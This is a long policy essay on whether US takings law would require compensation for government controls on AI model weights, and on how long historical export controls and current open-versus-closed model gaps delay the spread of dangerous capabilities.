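A ban on sales might not be a taking even when the goods are harmless. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders challenged a federal ban on selling eagle feathers, including those in artefacts made before the ban. The Court ruled for the government because the traders could still keep the artefacts, give them away or charge people to see them.

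Courts are also reluctant to make the government pay for security measures. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to free miners for work on more useful metals, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court held that it owed the owners nothing. *United States v. Caltex* (1952) went further and denied compensation for oil terminals in Manila that the Army had blown up as Japanese troops approached, although the government had paid for the fuel and vehicles.

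The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, has been especially unwilling to compensate businesses that depend on foreign trade. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), American engineers lost well-paid contracts in Libya when President Reagan imposed sanctions. The court held that they should have foreseen the risk because relations between the two countries were already bad. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993) and *B-West Imports v. United States* (1996), the court also rejected claims by firearms importers who had lost their import permits. It reasoned that a company whose business depends on a government permit has no property right in keeping it.

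*McCutchen v. United States* (2021) applied similar reasoning to possession. The government had classified bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, as machine guns and ordered owners to destroy them or hand them in. The Federal Circuit denied compensation because federal law had long banned new machine guns for civilians, so the owners had never had a right to possess anything that fell within the ban. Three years later, the Supreme Court held in another case that bump stocks are not machine guns. That weakens *McCutchen* as a precedent, but the principle that an existing law can limit what an owner acquires may survive.

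The closest match to an AI developer's position may be *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988). With the government's encouragement, private companies spent more than $200 million on a plant to reprocess spent nuclear fuel. The government then stopped the project because it feared the technology would help other countries make bombs. The Federal Circuit held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and the companies received no compensation.

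### Five acts against a $10 billion model

Suppose the weights of a closed model would sell for $10 billion. The figures are invented.

| What the government does | Owner's loss | Claim for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a government licence to export the weights | $4bn | Very weak |
| Forbids the owner to publish the weights | None, if staying closed earns more | Very weak |
| Forbids everyone, including the owner, to possess them | $10bn | Uncertain |
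| Seizes them for its own use | Up to $10bn | Very strong |
| Orders the owner to publish them | $9bn | Strong |

The export requirement removes 40% of the value, far less than Hadacheck lost. The developer can still sell at home, and after *Chang* and *B-West* it would struggle to show that it reasonably expected foreign trade to stay open. The developer might also have to apply for a government licence and be refused before a court would hear the claim.

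A ban on publishing costs most owners of closed models nothing, because they earn more by selling access. Suppose, though, that an owner expects to earn $10 billion by publishing its model and $8 billion by keeping it closed. The ban reduces its expected earnings by 20%, but like the traders in *Andrus*, it keeps its property (the weights) and can still use it. The ban also preserves the owner's trade secret, which publication would destroy.

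If the government bans possession and makes the owner delete the file, the owner loses the full $10 billion and has nothing left to use. The owner could point out that it trained the model lawfully and that no earlier law resembled the machine-gun ban in *McCutchen*. The government could answer with *Mugler*, *Allied-General*, and the warning in *Lucas* about personal property. The outcome might depend on the evidence of danger, since a court would more readily deny payment if tests showed that the model could disable hospital networks than if officials only suspected that it might. Under a registration rule like the one for select agents, most developers would keep their models and could claim only the cost of guards and paperwork.

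Seizure is the clearest taking, as *Horne* shows. The government would owe the market value, and perhaps more if it took over the developer's business for a time. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, and the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) that the owner could recover for the lasting loss of its customers as well as for the use of the plant. Officials could instead copy the weights and leave the original with the developer, who would keep selling access. Compensation is based on what the owner lost, so a court might award what a willing customer would pay a similar owner for a licence. If that were $500 million, the government could get the capability for a twentieth of the model's price.

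Forced publication leaves the owner with a $1 billion business hosting a model that anyone else can host. The 90% loss is slightly smaller than Hadacheck's, but the claim is much stronger because, under *Monsanto*, disclosure ends the right to exclude others, which is the property itself. Forced publication is also the only one of the five acts certain to spread the capability. Takings law therefore requires a government to pay heavily for publishing secret weights, but usually little for keeping them private.

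A developer has a weaker claim to compensation if the restriction is short. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking. Anthropic would have had little chance of compensation for the 18 days in June 2026 when it needed a government licence to give foreigners access to two of its models. A developer could argue that a freeze as long as Tahoe's would outlast its model's commercial life, whereas land keeps its value, but no court has ruled on that argument.

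Customers would have an even weaker claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a good price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the war. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. Legion, the legal software company that sued over the June letter, would have faced the same obstacle if it had asked for damages.

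European human-rights law draws a similar distinction. A state that takes property normally has to compensate the owner. If the state only controls how the owner uses the property, a court asks whether the burden on the owner is fair, and it can find the burden fair even without compensation.

### Forced disclosure in California

A milder form of forced disclosure already faces a court challenge. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including its sources, its owners and whether it contains personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

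In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while xAI's case continued. He accepted that details of datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but criticized xAI's pleading as "generalized, abstract" (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). xAI hadn't shown which secrets a summary would reveal. That is hard to show partly because the law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be, as LawAI points out. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published summaries, which makes it harder to argue that a developer can't comply without revealing valuable information.

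xAI appealed. A panel of the Ninth Circuit seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

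*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is a better precedent for developers. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to tell the state the ingredients of each brand, and allowed officials to publish them. The First Circuit struck the law down. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without payment. One judge in the majority thought that publishing a secret destroys its entire value, so the *Lucas* rule applied. The other would have limited that rule to land, but thought the law failed the *Penn Central* test. The ruling doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit.

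Even if xAI loses, an order to publish weights would be a different case. The owner could name the exact file, prove what it cost and show that publication would let anyone run the model. A summary of the training data might also help containment. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain data from training is probably the best safeguard against biological and chemical misuse, and that without some disclosure outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it.

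### Taking the company instead of the model

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the government half of the largest AI companies through a one-time 50% tax paid in stock, according to *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026). The government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful, which could include publishing a dangerous model's weights. It would then be containing the model as an owner, but a later administration could use the same shares to push for publication.

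In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy), the law professor Ilya Somin replies that the plan is an obvious taking. Stock is private property, and the government would gain control even if the transfer were called a tax. If the label were enough, he argues, the government could take over someone's house by calling it a tax payable in land-use rights. He accepts that the boundary between a tax and a taking can be unclear, but doesn't think this case is close. Sanders justifies the plan by saying that AI companies built their models from other people's work without permission. Somin points out that even if this is true, it is a reason to compensate the writers and artists, whereas the bill would pay the government.

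If Somin is right, the government would have to pay about $700 billion for half of OpenAI, which was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in autumn 2026. President Trump has preferred to negotiate. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, and that Trump said "I might" when asked about similar deals with the two AI companies. Somin considers this approach less obviously unconstitutional. Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that such deals are voluntary, because the government also controls a company's contracts and permits. They also worry that officials would hesitate to enforce rules that lowered the value of the government's shares, which is a particular problem if those rules restrict dangerous models.

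TikTok made a takings claim too, against the law that required ByteDance to sell its American business. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected it in December 2024, partly because ByteDance could still sell the business, so the law hadn't removed all its value. The Supreme Court considered only the free-speech claim. Those who think the government owed nothing compare the law to an import ban, which any company that trades across borders should expect. An American developer without foreign owners could more plausibly argue that it expected to keep its business.

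### Compulsory contracts under the Defense Production Act

The President needs legal authority to seize a company's model, even if the government pays for it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't take over the steel mills to prevent a strike, because Congress hadn't authorized him to. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A 1948 law on the military draft still lets the President take over the plant of a company that refuses certain military orders, with compensation, but nobody has tested whether it applies to model weights.

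The Defense Production Act still gives the government considerable power over companies. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes its main powers. The government can require a company to fill government orders first, which it does routinely. It can also make a company accept a contract, or allocate materials and services "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary. Officials used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but have barely used it since.

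In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, whose Pentagon contract prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have had an arguable case for demanding the existing model without those contractual limits. The case for making Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards would, in Rozenshtein's view, have been weaker, because retraining looks like an order for a new product, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. An expert quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) said that no government had used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Within days the administration had apparently dropped the threat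 and moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic would have had a weak takings claim against a compulsory contract at a fair price, because the government would have been paying for what it ordered. Anthropic's main objection was to the terms, which a takings claim would not have changed because the Takings Clause provides only for compensation.

In principle, the government could also use the allocation power to contain a model, by ordering a developer to supply only approved customers. *Central Eureka* suggests that the government might not have to pay for the developer's lost sales. But this would stretch a law meant to increase the supply of defence goods, and the law needs regular renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of the act's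 powers, though the administration was still invoking it in October to increase fuel production.

Export controls cost the government less than any of these powers, and officials know they are an effective threat. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior defence official, said he would use them and other executive tools against uncooperative companies. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no statute or published standard says when a company has failed to cooperate. Takings law gives officials who want access to a model another reason to make such threats, because they would have to pay for the model if they seized it but could threaten the developer's foreign sales at no cost.

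### Stronger property rights and larger bills

A state that strengthens private rights to contain models makes some of its own future controls more expensive. Suppose Congress gave developers a new exclusive right in their weights that outlasted a leak and covered distillation. The right would help them against thieves and imitators, but it would also raise the price of the model, perhaps from $10 billion to $14 billion, and the government would owe $4 billion more if it later seized the model. After a leak, the developer would still have property to claim compensation for, whereas under trade secret law it might have none.

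The effect depends on what the government does, however. Hadacheck's ownership of his land was undisputed, and he still got no compensation. A stronger right in weights would matter most if the government seized a model or forced its publication, and might help an owner ordered to delete one. It would add little to a claim over an export requirement or a ban on publishing, because the developer would still have the file and the right to exclude others from it. Congress could also provide from the start that the right never includes permission to publish or export a hazardous model. A developer couldn't then easily claim compensation for being barred from doing either, because the statute would never have given it that permission.

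The government can similarly weaken claims to existing kinds of property by announcing conditions early. In *Monsanto*, the result depended on when the company submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978, a statute guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, and the Court held that using or disclosing data from those years could be a taking. Congress then changed the law to specify how the EPA could use and disclose the data it received. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after that change, because it knew the terms and still chose to apply. An AI law could likewise specify what officials may do with the weights and test results that developers submit, so that developers know the terms before they apply for permission to release a model.

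Some scholars object that the government can't make a company give up its property in return for permission to do business. Their objection applies the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits the state's power to make people give up a right in exchange for a benefit. *Horne* gives the objection some support. The government had argued that growers accepted the programme by choosing to sell raisins, but the Court answered that permission to sell ordinary produce isn't a special favour from the state. It distinguished *Monsanto* by noting that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". A government licence for a model that can attack power stations would be closer to *Monsanto*, but a licence that covered every chatbot might not be.

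Advance notice doesn't defeat every claim. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a landowner could challenge limits on building in wetlands even though he acquired the land after the state imposed the limits. Otherwise, a state could escape the Takings Clause by waiting for property to change hands. Notice also weakens claims much less when developers trained their models before the law appeared.

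Musser advises legislators to include a compensation procedure. The pesticide law sent disputes about the value of data to arbitration first, and the Supreme Court accepted this in *Monsanto*. The Massachusetts tobacco law had no such procedure, and the First Circuit struck down the whole statute. With an arbitration clause, a state that underestimated what it owed would probably have to pay the difference but keep its law.

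## How long have public controls kept technical knowledge from spreading?

Past controls did little to stop a computer file from spreading once someone had published it. They worked for longer when people also needed scarce materials, skill or a large company's products to use the knowledge. Open-weight AI models have recently trailed closed ones by about two to seven months, depending on the measure, so a control that covers only closed weights delays the spread of their capabilities by roughly that long at best.

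### Encryption software

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991 American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a government licence. That June the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Users posted it on American bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and people abroad soon had copies.

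PGP also used a patented method, RSA, without permission from the company that controlled the patent. The company objected, but the patent applied only in the United States, and volunteers kept developing the program abroad. So neither an exclusive right nor a public-law control contained PGP.

Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had broken export law. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. By then his supporters had found that they could lawfully export PGP's source code in print, because the controls covered electronic files but not books. MIT Press published the code as a book in 1995. Zimmermann's company printed a later version on more than 6,000 pages, and over 70 volunteers in Europe scanned them and corrected the errors.

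(Nobody could do this with a large model. At two characters for each parameter and 5,000 characters a page, a trillion parameters would fill 400 million pages. But under American export rules a developer can simply publish the file.)

The controls had more effect on commercial products. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker would have to try 2^88 times as many to break the domestic version. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the export version in eight days, mostly using idle workstations.

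Some companies didn't want to maintain separate domestic and export versions, so they sold the weaker export version to Americans too. Meanwhile, foreign competitors supplied the encryption that American companies couldn't export. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000, the government let companies export most retail encryption products after a one-time review, and let people post source code online if they notified officials.

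For almost nine years after PGP appeared, export controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products, although anyone who looked for it could get it. This suited intelligence agencies, which can read more when most people don't encrypt their messages. The same result would be poor for controls on an AI model that can attack networks, because the criminals who would misuse the model are the people most likely to look for it.

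The weak products also did harm long after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers found that more than a third of the encrypted websites they checked still accepted export-grade keys. An attacker could trick some browsers into using such a key, then break the key for about $100 of rented computing.

### Gun designs

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then wrote to tell the company to remove them while officials decided whether the files needed a government licence. The company complied, but other people had already put copies on file-sharing sites.

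Defense Distributed sued in 2015 over the right to publish its files for 3D-printed guns online. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement. The Commerce Department took over the controls and wrote a special rule for such files, which an appeals court let take effect in 2021. The US government could then control uploads of the files, but the dispute had lasted eight years and anyone could find the files elsewhere.

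The rule didn't bind foreign designers either. In 2020 a designer in Germany released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that needs no commercial gun parts, and rebels in Myanmar have since made and used it. Each gun still takes tools, materials and many hours of work, whereas one person can run many copies of an AI model at once.

### The centrifuges that A. Q. Khan copied

Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs. In 1974 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist employed by a Dutch subcontractor, spent 16 days at a plant in Almelo translating secret centrifuge designs. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied designs and the names of suppliers.

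Pakistan probably had enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s, about ten years later. It had to obtain special steel, machine the rotors precisely and learn to keep thousands of centrifuges running together. European companies sold it many of the parts, partly because export controls covered components poorly. Governments tightened the rules when they realised what Pakistan was building.

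Khan's network later sold designs and parts to other countries. Iran made its first purchase in 1987 and announced that it had enriched uranium in 2006, though diplomacy accounts for some of the delay. Libya started buying in the late 1990s and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons programme in 2003. Controls on materials could still slow these countries after the designs had leaked. The nearest equivalent to these materials in AI is computing power, but running a finished model takes much less of it than training one.

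### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. For each day since 1 January, it took the strongest open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better. An open model could therefore count as having caught up with a slightly lower estimated score. If Epoch AI had required a higher score, the average would have been six months.

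Open models may trail closed ones by more than six months. They tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare their models for, and closed laboratories don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the same analysis, however, private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance and make the gap look larger.

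In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Each estimate comes from comparing a new open model with an older closed one.

The newest closed models can still be far ahead of open ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results.

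A later test by the evaluation company Vals found a smaller difference. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives on simulated company networks, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model that only approved customers can use. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

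### How much time a control on closed weights buys

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, and a foreign developer will publish an equally capable model in five months. A control on the closed weights can delay the spread of the ability only until then. How much time the control gains also depends on how soon the ability would have spread without it. In the last column, the foreign developer also has to wait three months for a review before publishing.

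| Without any control | Gain from controlling the closed weights | Gain from controlling both |
|---|---|---|
| The owner publishes at once | 5 months | 8 months |
| A thief posts the weights after 3 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| The closed weights stay private | None | 3 months |

The last row describes most of the strongest American models, since their owners want to keep the weights private anyway. For these models, only a rule that binds the open developer adds any delay.

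According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American ban on publishing weights would therefore have left the lag at about three months. A Chinese ban could have lengthened it to about six, provided no other country had an open model better than Ergo.

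The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Neither figure includes the time before a closed model's public release, when the developer and chosen partners can already use it to find flaws.

### Distillation and computing power

If open developers depend on distilling closed models, better defences against distillation should lengthen the lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did poorly on cyber exploits. This is plausible because an imitator can learn little about exploits from a closed model that refuses to write them.

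Nobody has measured how much of the progress in open models comes from distillation, so we can't say how many months stopping it would add to their lag behind the leaders. Developers have reportedly made distillation harder for Moonshot, but in November the company published a model that was about two months behind the leaders in general capability. Moonshot may have trained much of that model before the defences improved.

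Limits on computing power could lengthen the lag by slowing the training of the next open model. China has much less computing power to spare than the United States. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Limits on computing power could also keep people from running a model they have downloaded. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce this to 18 chips. Most criminals own far fewer than that, so they would have to rent them from a hosting company, which could check who they were.

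But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. So even if every hosting company turned away suspicious customers, a criminal with a good home computer might have the same ability about a year later. Hosting companies in other countries might accept suspicious customers anyway, and the low prices in the Vals test suggest that cost won't deter many attackers.

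### Does restriction move the risk elsewhere?

Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (not the LessWrong essay of the same name) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards hidden use, foreign hosting companies and smuggled chips, so officials see less of what people do with AI. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips before the Justice Department broke it up in 2025. He also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

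This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions increase the total risk. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot to write a report has little in common with a criminal looking for a hacking tool. The smugglers might have moved far more chips if the trade had been legal. Gomes's argument is more convincing about broad restrictions, which give many harmless users a reason to leave supervised services, than about a restriction on a few hazardous models. He doesn't oppose all controls, and would put safeguards in the chips themselves.

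Restrictions can also harm allies. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost Anthropic's models without warning in June 2026 and had no remedy under their contracts. If countries need such models to defend power grids and hospitals, a supplier's government can weaken those defences within days. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a backup. A ban on open weights would remove that backup, much as the encryption controls left foreign customers with weaker browsers.

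Defenders who have access to closed models can still be poorly served by them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that closed models mistook Hugging Face's investigation for an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, defends open models on the grounds that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both points can be true, since a large technology company can install a new defence much faster than a hospital. A government could help defenders without opening the weights to everyone by requiring developers to give vetted security teams versions that refuse fewer requests.

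CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2, the leading open model in June 2026, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing that month, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had made restrictions on Mythos pointless.

### Using the months to repair software

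The main reply to the critics is that defenders can do a lot in a few months if they get the strongest models first. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, after getting early access to Mythos, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement to better techniques for directing the models as well as to the models themselves.

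Other companies seem to have benefited too. A post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper on 13 large American companies that received Mythos. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected based on a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies, but only about 40% more based on a comparison with 26 large companies outside China. The paper counted flaws disclosed rather than attacks prevented, and Anthropic chose the 13 companies, which may already have been unusually good at security.

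A software fix protects people only after they install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used published Firefox fixes to work out how to attack versions that had not yet received them. It succeeded against six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers until users receive the update. Defenders need to shorten that delay as well as find more flaws.

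It is hard to say how much harm the head start prevented. Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from the start, because GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had changed. He became less confident after the surge of vulnerabilities in October. Defenders had already been using Mythos for more than four months when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so the limited damage afterwards doesn't show what would have happened if attackers had got the same ability in April.

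A delay helps less where defenders can't use the time. A browser maker can release a fix within days, but a hospital may depend on old equipment that nobody updates. A few months would help even less against biological weapons, where Amodei expects a defence to take years.
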